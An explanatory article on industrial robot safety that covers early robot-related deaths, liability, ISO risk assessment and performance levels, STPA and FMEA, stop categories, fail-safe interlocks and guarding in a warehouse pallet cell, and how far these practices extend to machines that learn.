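# Industrial robot and automation safety: established engineering practice and how far it applies to machines that learn

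## How factories learned to keep people safe from automatic machines

Industrial robot safety is the branch of engineering that protects people from robots, conveyors, driverless trucks and other machines that move without anyone at the controls. Engineers identify what could hurt someone in an installation and use fences, switches and sensors to protect people from those dangers. They also calculate how often these devices could fail, test the finished installation, and control who may enter or alter it. They developed most of this practice for machines that repeat a program. Machines that learn their behaviour from data now do some of the same work, and it is still unclear how much of the older practice applies to them.

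The first industrial robot, Unimate, started operating in 1961 at a General Motors plant in New Jersey. It weighed 4,000 pounds, according to the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) in *Industrial Robots Make Production Safe and Efficient*. It pulled parts from a die-casting machine, which forms metal parts in a mould (Layne, 2023, *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*), and ANSI adds that it welded them onto car bodies. The work exposed people to exhaust gas and the risk of losing a limb, so the robot was partly a safety measure.

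*Safety problems with Industrial Robots and FTA* (Kawaguchi, Sugimoto and colleagues, 1982) describes how the common "playback" robot worked. A worker moved the arm through the job once, often with push buttons on a hand-held box called a teach pendant. The controller stored the positions and their order, and the arm then ran through them repeatedly. Signals from neighbouring machines could hold it at one step or release it to the next. Nothing in this arrangement detected people, so the arm made the same movements even if someone stood in its path.

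Kawaguchi and colleagues, who worked at Japan's state institute for industrial safety, explained why robots were dangerous in a new way. The dangerous parts of older machines were mostly inside their frames, while a robot arm sweeps through the space around its base, where people walk. A crane does that too, but under an operator's control. A robot standing still might only be waiting for a signal to move. People also had to go near it constantly to teach it, clean its tools and, above all, repair it. In about three quarters of the answers to a 1981 trade survey that they cite, the average time between breakdowns was under 1,000 hours.

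### Three early deaths

The history of automation safety has included warehouse machines from the start. Robert Williams, aged 25, worked at Ford's casting plant in Flat Rock, Michigan, where one-ton carts with mechanical arms moved castings on and off the shelves of a five-storey parts store. In January 1979 he climbed into the racks while the carts were live, and one of them struck and killed him. The machine kept running, and by Layne's account half an hour passed before anyone found him.

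Accounts disagree about much of the rest. An Associated Press report in The Michigan Daily, *Family of robot victim wins suit* (1983), says that an arm hit his head on 25 January while he was fetching parts by hand because the machine had given wrong stock counts. Judge Sullivan's opinion for the Michigan Court of Appeals, *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc* (1987), says that a transfer vehicle crushed him from behind on 26 January while he was investigating a malfunction. The family and Litton, the robot's maker, also disputed the safeguards. According to Computer History Museum's *Robot Kills Auto Worker*, the family claimed that the robot had none, not even a warning noise. Litton replied that it had supplied a lockout, which isolates a machine from its power and locks it off before anyone goes in. It said that Ford had let Williams enter with the lockout off and without the training Litton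 provided. A jury found Litton negligent in 1983 and awarded the family $10 million. No court ever tried Litton's allegations against Ford, but some retellings, such as Hackaday's *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood*, present the missing training as fact.

Kawasaki Heavy Industries took a licence from Unimate's maker in 1968 and finished its first robot in 1969, according to Kawasaki Robotics' *A Project to Make Japan's First Domestically*. On 4 July 1981, Kenji Urada, a 37-year-old maintenance worker at the company in Akashi, Japan, went to check a faulty robot. Opening the barrier around it would have cut the power, but he climbed over and apparently started the robot by accident. The arm pinned him against a neighbouring machine. News reports differ on whether it crushed him or stabbed him in the back. His colleagues did not know the controls and could not stop the robot,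 although Hackaday points out that opening the barrier would have stopped it.

Labour inspectors found that the workers knew too little about the machines and that the machines were not regulated enough. The plant removed the robot and put man-high fences around its other two. Japan's safety ordinance had no special rules for industrial robots until 1983, according to Fujimori's *産業用ロボットの特別規制について*. The rules may have been a response to accidents like this one, but the timing alone does not prove it.

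The 1984 case is by far the best documented, because the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) sent a team to the plant a month later. *Occupational Fatality Associated with a Robot*, a notice from NIOSH's parent agency, the CDC, places the death in Michigan. NIOSH's *Fatal Accident Summary Report* describes a Unimate robot that took a casting from a die-casting machine, dipped it in a tank and fed it to a trimming press, in 27 steps lasting about a minute. A rail with an interlocked gate was meant to keep people out, but it left a 32-inch gap beside the gate and a 19-inch gap at the far end of the rail.

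On 21 July an operator with 15 years' experience went into the robot's work area, probably to blow scrap metal off the floor with an air gun. He had finished a one-week course on the robot three weeks earlier. The back of the robot pinned him against a steel "safety pole" installed to limit the arm's movement if it went out of control. The robot stalled against his chest and kept pushing. A worker nearby heard the air hose hissing for 10 to 15 minutes before he went to look. The rescuers could not move the robot with its own teach pendant and had to fetch one from another robot. The operator died five days later.

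The company replaced the rail with a chain-link fence, and in December NIOSH issued a national warning, *Preventing the Injury of Workers by Robots* (1984). CDC called the worker's death the first documented robot death in the United States, although the Detroit jury had reached its verdict on Williams a year earlier. Perhaps the investigators did not think of storage carts as robots. Layne, a NIOSH researcher, now dates the first such death to 1979. That may not be the world's first, because in 1987 a Japanese official counted ten deaths over nine years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Japan Workers Killed by Industrial Robots*.

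NIOSH thought the major factor in the 1984 death "may have been the behavior of the victim". Staying out would have saved him, but the 32-inch gap was about as wide as a doorway, and colleagues had already seen him inside and warned him, so training and warnings had failed before that day. He was even less to blame for the danger from the pole, which was itself a safety device. Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin (1986), in *Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee*, noted that neither he nor the managers had recognised that someone could be trapped between it and the robot.

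Sanderson and colleagues compared the case with four deaths in Japan and found the same pattern in all five. The victims, who were experienced and trained, went in to fix something and got past a safety measure. The robot then caught them from behind and pressed them against other equipment. A safeguard therefore has to protect people who know the machine well and have a reason to go in. Human error was not the only cause. The Japanese official attributed six of the ten deaths to unexpected robot movements, and Kawaguchi and colleagues traced about half of the near misses in one survey to faults in the robot itself.

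### The basic terms, in one warehouse cell

One example is a warehouse cell in which a robot arm unloads pallets behind a fence. Driverless trucks bring the pallets in through an opening guarded by a light curtain, a row of light beams that triggers a stop when something breaks them. About six times an hour a person goes in through a gate, perhaps to pick up a fallen box.

A hazard is anything that could injure someone, such as the swing of the arm, the gap between the arm and a fence post, or a box slipping from the gripper. Risk combines how bad the injury could be with how likely it is. A fence around the arm greatly reduces the risk, though the arm is still a hazard.

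The fence, the gate switch and the light curtain are safeguards. A safety function is something the control system does whose failure would raise the risk of injury. For the gate, the function might be to stop the arm when the gate opens and keep it stopped until someone outside has closed the gate and pressed reset. The gate switch, the controller that reads it and the contactors that cut power to the motors are all part of this function, and a fault in any of them can make it fail. Engineers call a stop triggered by a safeguard a protective stop, and one triggered by a person pressing a button an emergency stop.

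An interlock prevents a dangerous action unless a stated condition holds. The gate has one, so the arm cannot run while the gate is open. An interlock can also exist purely as logic, such as a rule that a truck may not drive in until the arm has drawn back. Such logic usually runs in a programmable logic controller, or PLC, an industrial computer that reads its sensors, runs its program and sets its outputs many times a second. Where an error could injure someone, installers use a safety version that checks itself for faults. Urada's death showed that the gate interlock protects only people who use the gate.

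The safe state is the condition the machine must reach when something goes wrong, usually standstill with the power removed. A machine that becomes safe when it loses power is fail-passive. A stopped machine can still injure someone if its power is on. The robot in Michigan had stopped moving, but its drive was still pushing. Kawaguchi and colleagues describe a man who saw a badly machined part on a conveyor, noticed that the loading robot was standing still, and climbed up to remove the part. He probably tripped a switch that the robot's program was waiting for, and the arm came down on his back.

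Cutting the power can itself be dangerous. Kawaguchi and colleagues warned that a gripper is more likely to throw its load in a sudden stop, which is one reason engineers distinguish several ways of stopping. The gate function therefore assumes that the pallet arm stops when its motors lose power and that it does no harm while stopping.

### Who answers for what

The robot maker is responsible for the safety of the arm and its controller. The system integrator, the firm that combines the robot with its gripper, conveyors, trucks and fences, is responsible for the cell as a whole. The employer is responsible for how people use it: training, supervision, maintenance, and keeping the safeguards in place. Kawaguchi and colleagues had already seen that the maker cannot ensure safety alone, because every customer uses the robot differently. For example, the same arm poses different hazards when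 fitted with a suction gripper than with a welding torch.

One firm may hold two of the roles. OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, notes in its manual *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety* that some makers and some employers do their own integration. Litton designed and built the whole store at Flat Rock. The die-casting company was a small supplier that had bought a used robot and fitted it into an existing line. Sanderson and colleagues feared that such firms would lack the resources to do this safely, and wanted robot makers to act as consultants to them.

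The Williams case shows how this division affects who pays after an accident. Litton settled with the family for less than the $10 million and then tried to recover the money from Ford, citing Ford's alleged promises about training and the lockout. Sullivan held that the two firms had distinct duties. A maker must not sell a defective machine, and an employer must supervise and instruct the people who work with it. A maker found negligent pays for its own negligence even if the employer broke a promise. In the state's Supreme Court, Justice Levin (1989), in *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc*, upheld the result because Ford had never expressly agreed to cover Litton's losses. Chief Justice Riley, in the same case, explained that injured workers sue the maker because workers' compensation law bars them from suing their employer. These rulings concern financial liability under Michigan law, and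 other places divide it differently.

Standards set out good practice for each party. Kawaguchi and colleagues wrote that in 1982 Japan had no rules for the safe use of robots, and that the big car plants relied on experience they did not publish. Two years later the American robot industry had a draft standard. Sanderson and colleagues report that, under this draft, chains, ropes and railings only warn people to stay away, and a more serious hazard may need a six-foot fence with an interlocked gate.

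Today's international machine safety standards come in three layers. At the top, ISO 12100 sets out general principles for assessing risk in any machine and for the order in which to apply measures that reduce it. The middle layer covers methods and devices that many machines share. ISO 13849, for example, deals with how reliable a safety function must be. The lowest layer covers one type of machine at a time, and its rules prevail where they differ from the general ones. For robots that standard is ISO 10218. Hackaday describes the 2025 edition as having two parts, the first for robot makers and the second for those who integrate complete systems. The United States has adopted the ISO text as its national robot standard. Driverless trucks have their own standard, ISO 3691-4, so the pallet cell falls under at least two sets of machine rules that somebody has to reconcile.

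### Four kinds of machine

Most of these rules developed around machines whose movements somebody had programmed in advance, but not every robot arm that might unload the pallets today works that way.

An arm running a fixed program goes to the same stored positions every time. If a truck leaves the pallet a few inches out of place, the arm misses the box or crushes it. People can learn most of the arm's movements, but OSHA warns that some movements in complex programs happen so rarely that they surprise workers.

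In a sensor-guided program, a camera measures where the boxes are and a rule turns the measurement into a movement. The arm's path varies from pallet to pallet, but an engineer can read the fixed rule and work out the furthest point it could send the arm to.

A trained and frozen machine contains a learned component, such as a neural network that chooses where to grip. The supplier trains the network by adjusting millions of internal numbers on example images, then stops training before delivery, so the integrator tests the same machine that will later run. But no programmer wrote the rule for choosing a grip, and an engineer cannot predict by reading the numbers how the machine will handle a torn box or a strange label.

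A machine that keeps learning in use adjusts those numbers based on its own work. Tests done on Monday may not describe how the arm behaves on Friday, even if nobody has touched it. European law uses the term "self-evolving behaviour" for roughly this kind of machine.

Kawaguchi and colleagues sorted robots by type of control too, from fixed sequences to "intelligent" robots that choose their actions by sensing, and concluded that the type made little difference to the danger. The danger came from a powerful arm that could move in many directions under automatic control. This still holds for the fence and the gate switch, which protect against all four kinds of machine, provided that the arm's reach, strength and speed stay within what the engineer assumed and that cutting the power still stops it. Kawaguchi and colleagues also expected intelligent robots to move in ways that people could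 not predict at all, and thought that safety would then require the robot itself to detect people and respond. If a learned component does the detecting, it becomes part of the safety function, and the difference between the four kinds matters a great deal.

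## Finding the hazards and setting how much protection is needed

Before anyone chooses a fence or a gate switch, someone has to work out what in the installation could hurt people, and how badly. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) sets out the general procedure in ISO 12100 and is revising the 2010 edition. According to DIN's *Safety of machinery* (2026), a notice from Germany's standards body, the public could comment on the latest draft until September 2026.

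An earlier draft, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), has five steps. The designer sets the limits of the machine, identifies its hazards, estimates the risk from each one, decides whether that risk needs reducing and, if so, reduces it. The designer then repeats the steps, because a protective measure can create a new hazard, as the steel pole in Michigan did. ISO counts both system integrators and users who make changes that affect safety as designers, so for the pallet cell the job falls first to the integrator.

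### The limits of the cell

The limits describe the machine, the people around it and the conditions it works in. Suppose the arm stands in the middle of a fenced area and can reach about three metres in any direction, or further with a box in its gripper. It lifts boxes off the pallet with suction cups and sets them on a conveyor that runs out through a small hole in the fence. Trucks bring pallets in through another opening and take the empty ones out the same way. A camera hangs over the pallet, and sensors along the conveyor detect passing boxes. The gate for people is on the far side, with the reset button next to it, outside the fence.

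The integrator also has to describe who comes near the robot. ISO includes operators, maintenance workers and trainees, but also people who work on the next machine, office staff, and visitors who know nothing about the robot. The limits also cover time, such as how long a suction cup or a gate switch lasts, and the material the robot handles. If the integrator writes "dry, undamaged boxes up to 25 kilograms", wet and torn boxes are outside the limits, but they will arrive anyway, so the integrator has to plan for them.

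The limits include "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use the designer did not intend but could have predicted from ordinary human behaviour. ISO's examples include taking the path of least resistance and being under pressure to keep the machine running. Walking into the cell behind a truck because the gate is 20 metres away is foreseeable misuse. The integrator may leave out misuse that is illegal or that nobody could readily predict, but must include cyberattacks that could affect safety.

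### The jobs people do inside the fence

ISO's draft lists 15 tasks to check for hazards, as a minimum. In this cell, the trucks and the conveyor do two of them, feeding the machine and removing the product. Nearly all the tasks that still take a person through the gate are further down the list: clearing a jam, restarting after an unplanned stop, finding a fault, cleaning and repair. An integrator can easily miss these jobs by picturing only normal operation, when nobody is inside the cell.

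Accident records show how dangerous maintenance around robots can be. Layne searched the short descriptions in the US census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot" and "driverless", and read every match. The search found 41 deaths between 1992 and 2017, 34 involving stationary robots and 7 involving mobile ones. At least 24 of the deaths happened during maintenance. The records describe the maintenance task for 17 of these, and in 12 it was unjamming, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. Layne also mentions a worker who was crushed by a laser-guided forklift that started up again while the worker was removing debris from it. The same could happen with the trucks that serve the pallet cell.

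A keyword search misses cases where the record uses another word for the robot. Layne did not search for "manipulator" or "AMR" (autonomous mobile robot) and thinks the count is probably too low. The true share of cases involving maintenance may also be well above 24 in 41, because maintenance came up in 42% of cases in the first half of the period and 73% in the second, when the descriptions were more detailed. Keyword searches also return irrelevant cases. OSHA's *Accident Search Results* for "robot" include an employee crushed by a robot arm in February 2024, but also one who died of natural causes.

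*Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Sener and Chen, 2024) covers injuries that people mostly survived. It found 77 robot accidents from 2015 to 2022 in the reports that US employers must send OSHA after severe injuries. Stationary robots were involved in 54 of them, which caused 66 injuries, mainly finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. Mobile robots were involved in the other 23, which caused 27 injuries, mainly broken legs and feet. Because the injuries differ, the integrator should assess the trucks separately from the arm. Mobile robots account for 30% of these accidents and 17% of the deaths in Layne's study, but the two studies cover different years and degrees of injury, so the comparison does not prove that mobile robots are becoming more dangerous. The data also omit any accidents that employers did not report, and Sanders and colleagues wanted the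 reports' descriptions to be more detailed and structured.

The largest study of accidents by task is a Korean one, *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* (Lee, Shin and Lim, 2021), which covers 369 accidents from government statistics and investigation reports for 2009 to 2019. Lee and colleagues classed 46% of the accidents as happening during operation, 43% during maintenance and 11% during installation or preparation. They explain that the "operation" accidents involved abnormal work, such as pulling out a foreign object without properly stopping the robot. Much of this work would probably count as maintenance in Layne's study of American deaths, which may be why operation appears to have a much smaller share there.

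They also examined three real risk assessments from large electronics manufacturers and concluded that all three left out the workers' state of mind, the organisation of the work and problems with the wider system. They blame such omissions for Korea's 30 to 40 robot accidents a year. The evidence for this is weak, because they trace none of the 369 accidents to any of the three assessments, and one assessment did include four "managerial" hazards. More worryingly, in two of the three cases people worked within two metres of a robot with no barrier, protected by helmets, goggles and earplugs.

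Most robot injuries are much less serious than the ones in these studies. Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, found 1,076 claims, 85% of which involved only medical costs or at most a week off work. About a fifth came from overexertion, such as lifting parts while loading a robot, and in at least 19% the robot had no power. Stopping the arm would not prevent a back strain from lifting a box. Claims fell by about half over the 20 years, and Suresh and colleagues think better safety standards may have helped. They could not calculate injury rates, though, because they lacked reliable employee numbers. Their count also leaves out most very large employers, which tend to insure themselves, and workers who were afraid to claim.

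None of these four studies counts the hours people spent near robots, so they cannot show that an hour of clearing jams is more dangerous than an hour of watching production, or how likely an accident is in any one cell. They still agree well enough for the integrator to make a list of tasks, which does not require an accident rate. A clean record at the integrator's own sites is less useful. ISO warns designers not to presume that few or no accidents means low risk.

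### Changing the design before adding safeguards

ISO 12100 sets an order of preference for dealing with each hazard. The designer should first try to remove or reduce the hazard by changing the machine. Safeguards come next, for whatever risk is left. Information, such as warnings, instructions and training, comes last. The table applies this order to five situations in the pallet cell.

| What someone does | How it could hurt them | Change to the design | Safeguard | Information |
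|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks up a fallen box | The arm starts and crushes them against a fence post | Slope the floor so that boxes slide to a hatch in the fence | Gate that stops the arm | Rule on who may enter |
| Clears a conveyor jam | The rollers start turning when the box comes free | Move the bend where boxes jam outside the fence | Gate that stops the conveyor too | Steps for clearing a jam |
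| Wipes the camera or a sensor | A sensor registers the hand as a box, and the arm moves | Mount it where people can reach it from outside | Gate that stops the arm | Cleaning schedule |
| Teaches the arm a new stacking pattern | The arm makes an unexpected move at close range | Prepare the pattern on a computer outside | Slow speed while someone is inside | Training |
| Walks in behind a truck | The truck or the arm hits them | Make the opening barely wider than a pallet | Light curtain | Floor markings |

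ISO prefers design changes because they are likely to keep working, while even good safeguards can fail or be defeated, and people may not follow instructions. A sensor outside the fence protects a hurried cleaner as well as a careful one. ISO also does not allow training or experience to replace practicable design changes or safeguards. The helmets and goggles in the Korean cases are near the bottom of this order of preference.

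Designers can also use geometry to prevent crushing, by making the gap between two moving parts either wide enough for a body to fit safely or too narrow for anything to get in. Either would have helped in Michigan, where the gap between the robot and the pole was wide enough for a person to enter but too narrow to be safe. Designers then need to check each change for new hazards. For example, a sloping floor brings boxes to the hatch, but people who do go in might slip on it.

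### How reliable the gate has to be

The sloping floor and better sensor positions will not keep everyone out, so the cell still needs a gate that stops the arm. The integrator has to decide how reliable that safety function must be and express this as a required performance level, from a to e. If the standard for that type of machine sets a level, the integrator uses it. Otherwise, the integrator can use the risk graph method in an annex of ISO 13849-1, the standard on safety-related control systems.

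The engineer imagines the cell without the safety function and judges whether an injury would be slight or serious (permanent or fatal), whether people are exposed to the hazard rarely or often, and whether avoiding the harm is possible or "scarcely possible". Each combination of answers leads to one required level of protection.

| Injury | Exposure | Avoidance possible | Avoidance scarcely possible |
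|---|---|---|---|
| Slight | Infrequent | a | b |
| Slight | Frequent | b | c |
| Serious | Infrequent | c | d |
| Serious | Frequent | d | e |

An arm that can lift 25-kilogram boxes can kill, so the injury is serious. According to *ISO 13849* (2026), a post on the technical blog TechOverflow, exposure is frequent if it happens more than once every 15 minutes or takes up more than a twentieth of the machine's operating time. Six entries an hour is one every ten minutes, so exposure at the gate is frequent by the first test alone. The second test's limit is 24 minutes in an eight-hour shift, which 48 entries would reach at 30 seconds each.

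The last factor is avoidance. If the person could get out of the way, the gate needs PL d. If not, it needs PL e, which allows roughly a tenth as many dangerous failures per hour.

The 2023 edition of the standard makes it harder to argue for d on the grounds that the people who enter know the cell, the arm is large and easy to see, and there is room to step back. DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), a guide from Germany's statutory accident insurers, explains that the engineer now considers five factors when judging whether a person can avoid the danger. Any one of three makes avoidance scarcely possible, even if the users are skilled: the danger arises too fast, there is no space to escape, or the person cannot perceive the danger in time. The other two, the skill of the users and the complexity of the operation, count against avoidance only in combination with other factors.

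In the pallet cell, someone bending down for a box may have their back to the arm, like the five victims that Sanderson and colleagues compared, and the arm can start suddenly. PL e is therefore the better-supported choice here, unless the integrator slows the arm or gives people more room and a clear view of it.

DGUV notes that the standard normally assumes the dangerous event will happen, but lets the engineer lower the result by one level if the event's probability is low. The engineer must justify and document this, although the 2023 edition no longer explains how to estimate the probability. The same gate could therefore come out at c, d or e, depending on two judgements that competent people might disagree on.

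The letter therefore records someone's reasoning and should not be treated as a measurement. Anyone reviewing the cell needs to see why the engineer thought a person could get away from the arm, especially since the firm that makes this judgement often also pays for the equipment. In doubtful cases it makes sense to choose the stricter level, because a mistake in that direction results in a more expensive circuit.

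Arguing for long over the required PL is probably a waste of effort, though. ISO advises putting resources into reducing risk rather than estimating it with absolute precision, and in this cell the design work can change the required PL. If the sloping floor cuts entries from six an hour to three, and each lasts less than a minute, exposure becomes infrequent. The gate then needs only PL d, even if nobody could avoid the arm, and people are in danger less often.

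### What the gate function has to do

A performance level sets how reliably a safety function must work, but the function can still be the wrong one. If the specification is only "the arm shall stop when the gate opens", an integrator could build it to PL e and still leave the conveyor running, or let the arm restart as soon as the gate swings shut behind someone who has gone in.

DGUV lists what a full specification now has to contain. For the gate it might look like this:

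- **Trigger:** the gate opens while the cell is in automatic operation.
- **Reaction:** the arm and the conveyor stop and stay stopped, and no truck may enter.
- **Response time:** the arm is at rest before a person walking in could reach it.
- **Restart:** the gate is closed, someone outside has pressed and released the reset button, and someone then gives a separate start command.
- **Loss of power:** brakes hold the arm up, and the gripper keeps hold of its box.
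- **Demand:** about six times an hour.
- **Required performance level:** e.

The word "released" is needed because the controller has to detect a change in the reset signal, so that a button someone has taped down will not restart the cell. Each of the other operating modes, such as teaching, needs its own entry. Someone must review the whole specification before design work starts, while mistakes are still easy to correct.

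The best-known evidence that such mistakes matter comes from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. It analysed 34 incidents in which control systems had failed, and classified each by its primary cause. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* (2004) gives the results:

| Primary cause | Share of 34 incidents |
|---|---|
| Inadequate specification | 44% |
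| Changes after commissioning | 20% |
| Design and implementation | 15% |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% |

In about 65% of the incidents, the main cause was present before normal operation began. Later changes were the main cause in another fifth.

The percentages are less exact than they look, because specification accounts for only about 15 incidents and each incident is worth three percentage points. The cases include an acid spill and a listing drilling rig as well as crushed workers, and HSE chose them to teach lessons, so they may not be typical of control failures in general. They are also old. HSE states on its page for *Out of control* (2003) that the analysis has not changed since the first edition of 1995, but that the lessons remain valid. That is plausible for specification, because a better PLC will still carry out a wrong instruction.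 The figures cannot show what share of failures in a modern warehouse comes from specification.

### Looking for dangerous commands

Engineers have traditionally looked for faults one component at a time. In a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), they list the parts, ask how each one could fail, and trace the effects. For the gate, they would find that a switch can stick, a wire can break, and the contacts of a contactor can weld together and keep the motor powered. The reliability calculation requires this knowledge of how parts fail. But because FMEA starts from a failed part, it can miss accidents that happen when every part works as its designer intended.

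Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed a method for finding how these accidents could happen, called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). It treats safety as a problem of control. Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of which people, computers and machines control which others, with commands going down and feedback coming up. For each command, they ask when it would be dangerous to give it, withhold it, give it at the wrong time, continue it for too long or stop it too soon. Finally, they look for reasons a controller might do any of these things.

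One command in the pallet cell is the safety PLC's permission for the arm to move. Its row in the analysis could look like this:

| Command | Not given | Given when dangerous | Wrong time | Wrong duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Let the arm move | The arm stands still, and people go in to find out why | Someone is still inside after a colleague has closed the gate and pressed reset | The arm starts while the gate is still closing | The arm keeps moving after the gate opens |

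Two people went into the cell, one came out, and the colleague who pressed reset could not see behind the pallet. The gate switch correctly registered a closed gate, the button worked, and the PLC ran its program without a fault. The error was in the program's premise that a closed gate and a pressed button mean an empty cell. The analysts can therefore write a requirement that the arm must not start until a person or a device has confirmed that nobody is inside. The integrator might meet it by putting the reset button where the whole cell is visible, or by adding a sensor that detects people behind the pallet.

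A careful engineer could find this problem without STPA. "Restart after unscheduled stop" is on ISO's task list, and ISO requires a view from the main operating position that lets the operator confirm that nobody is in danger. STPA adds a routine for asking the question about every command, including those that pass between the arm and the trucks, where it may not occur to any single supplier to ask. STPA does not give a failure rate, so it cannot show whether the gate circuit reaches PL e. The integrator of a cell like this therefore has good reason to use STPA to decide what the safety functions must do and FMEA to check whether the parts will do it.

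### The assumption behind the list

All of this work rests on the assumption that the designer can list beforehand what the machine might do. This assumption holds well enough for fixed and sensor-guided programs, whose movements an engineer can work out in advance.

With a trained arm, the integrator can plan for the worst case, a movement anywhere within reach at full speed, and the gate function covers that. Planning this way is weaker when the danger depends on the particular movement. A trained arm might pull a box from the bottom of a stack and bring the rest down through the truck opening, and nobody can be sure of having listed every such movement. STPA has a similar difficulty, because analysts can list the commands a learned component can give, such as "grip here", but not all the situations in which it will give them.

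ISO has started to address this in its draft. The designer has to consider limits on the use of artificial intelligence, such as the type of data it was trained on, and the draft now lists "unintended self-evolving behaviour" among the reasons a machine may malfunction. The integrator must therefore consider learned behaviour, but still has to work out what that behaviour could be.

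## Stopping the machine and keeping people at a distance

The specification for the pallet cell's gate requires the arm to be at rest before a person walking in could reach it. Whether the cell meets this requirement depends on how the arm stops, which faults could prevent it from stopping, and how far the gate and the light curtain are from the danger.

### Three ways to stop

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. In a category 0 stop, the motors lose power at once and the brakes bring the arm to rest. In a category 1 stop, the motors slow the arm under control and lose power once it has stopped. A category 2 stop slows the arm the same way but leaves the power on, so the motors hold the arm in position.

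Universal Robots, a Danish maker of robot arms, uses a category 0 stop when the arm exceeds a safety limit or the controller detects a fault. A faulty controller should not be relied on to steer the arm to a halt. But according to Universal Robots' *Glossary*, each joint brakes as fast as it can in a category 0 stop, so the arm may leave its programmed path, whereas a category 1 stop keeps it on the path. Hard stops also wear the joint brakes, and *Stop Category*, a page from another robot maker, Rainbow Robotics, advises against them unless they are unavoidable. If every opening of the pallet cell's gate caused a hard stop, there would be 48 in an eight-hour shift.

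A sudden power cut can also drop the load. If the vacuum pump for the suction cups loses power together with the motors, the box may fall on the person who has just opened the gate. The integrator can give the pump its own supply and add a valve that traps the vacuum if that supply fails too. The arm also needs spring-loaded brakes that close when the power goes off, or it will sink under its own weight. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the 2011 and 2025 editions of ISO 10218 and finds that the new edition requires a robot to hold a safe position when the power fails and explicitly covers gravity and stored energy.

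Category 1 suits ordinary entry through the gate best. The arm slows with the box still in its grip, and has no power by the time someone is working next to it. Robot makers differ on which category to use. Universal Robots lists category 2 for stops triggered by safeguards, while ABB's *Safety manual for robot* offers a choice of 0 or 1. Category 2 allows a quicker restart, but people depend on the controller to keep a powered arm still. In 2020 the German Aerospace Center (DLR) warned users of three Universal Robots models that an error in an encoder, the sensor that measures a joint's position, could cause unexpected movement (Hamrikova, Hartmann and colleagues, 2026, *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration*).

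Schneider Electric's *Definitions*, a help page for its drives, warns that the controlled slowing in a category 1 stop is not itself safety-relevant. If the slowing fails, the arm may keep moving until the power goes off, so a safety timer should cut the power after a fixed delay whether or not the arm has stopped. The integrator has to plan for the longer stop that such a failure causes.

All three categories depend on a machine being safe at standstill, but a balancing robot falls over without power.

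### Making faults stop the machine

The fail-safe principle is to design the circuit so that a fault stops the machine, just as a dangerous condition would. While the gate is shut, a current flows through its switch, and the controller lets the arm run only while it receives that current. Opening the gate interrupts the current and stops the arm, and so does a broken wire or a loose plug. A switch that sent a signal only when the gate opened would also stop the arm as long as the wiring was intact. But if a forklift cut the cable, opening the gate would no longer stop the arm, and nobody would have been warned of the fault.

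Some faults can keep the arm powered when the gate opens. Two crushed wires can touch and carry the current past the open switch, or a contactor can weld shut. Engineers therefore build two channels, with two switch contacts on separate wires and two contactors in series, either of which can cut the power. The controller compares the channels and prevents the arm from restarting if they differ. Without this comparison, the first fault could go unnoticed for years, until a second one stopped the gate from cutting the power.

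The switch on a gate can stick. An ordinary switch relies on a spring to separate its contacts, and the spring may be too weak to break a small weld between them. In a switch with forced-opening contacts, the gate's movement pushes the contacts apart through rigid parts.

The safety PLC can also freeze with its outputs still on. A watchdog timer, a separate circuit, switches those outputs off unless the program resets the timer at regular, very short intervals. The timer detects a program that has stopped running, but not one that runs on time and follows a bad rule, such as treating a closed gate as proof that the cell is empty.

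These measures must cover the whole chain from the gate to the motors. Hartmann and colleagues report that the 2025 robot standard requires PL d for the safety functions of larger robots, and Universal Robots' certificates are also for PL d. If the risk assessment requires PL e, wiring the gate to a stop input rated PL d is not enough. The integrator may be able to reach PL e by adding external contactors that cut the arm's power, or to lower the required level by changing the cell.

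### Preventing an unexpected restart

OSHA describes a service worker who cleaned the reflector of a light-beam sensor while a robot was in automatic mode. The robot's program had been waiting for a signal from that sensor. Once the reflector was clean, the signal came, and the robot continued along its path and struck the worker. OSHA lists poor safeguarding and the lack of a lockout among the possible causes.

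The manual reset in the gate's specification prevents this kind of accident if the person has to pass a safeguard to get in, because a sensor signal alone can no longer restart the arm. Closing the gate must not restart it either, since a draught or a colleague could close it.

The position of the reset button matters as much as its wiring. ISO 13855, the 2024 standard on where to place safeguards, requires extra protection against an unexpected reset or restart wherever a whole person can fit inside the guarded space, such as a sensor that detects people inside. Without such a sensor, the integrator has to check that nobody inside can reach the reset button over, under, through or around the safeguard. Otherwise someone in a hurry could put an arm through the fence and start the robot while standing next to it.

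### Choosing a safeguard for each way in

Most of the boundary needs only a fixed guard, such as fence panels that nobody can remove without tools. A fixed guard has no electronics to fail, and a strong enough one also stops a box that flies out of the gripper. A light curtain cannot stop a box, and ISO's distance rules do not cover thrown objects, so the pallet opening may need a solid screen on the side boxes could fly from.

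People enter six times an hour, so they need a gate with an interlock. A simple interlock is enough if the arm always stops before they can reach it. Suppose the gate is one metre from the nearest point the arm can reach. At the walking speed of 1,600 millimetres per second that ISO assumes, a person covers that distance in about 0.6 seconds. An arm that takes 0.5 seconds to stop will be stationary by then, but one that takes two seconds will still be moving.

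For the slower arm, the integrator can fit a lock that keeps the gate shut until the arm has stopped moving. Schneider Electric warns users to keep everyone out while an axis coasts to rest after losing power. A person presses a button to request entry, the arm puts down its box, and the gate opens. This sequence also avoids many hard stops. The gate then needs a release on the inside, because the lock can trap someone there.

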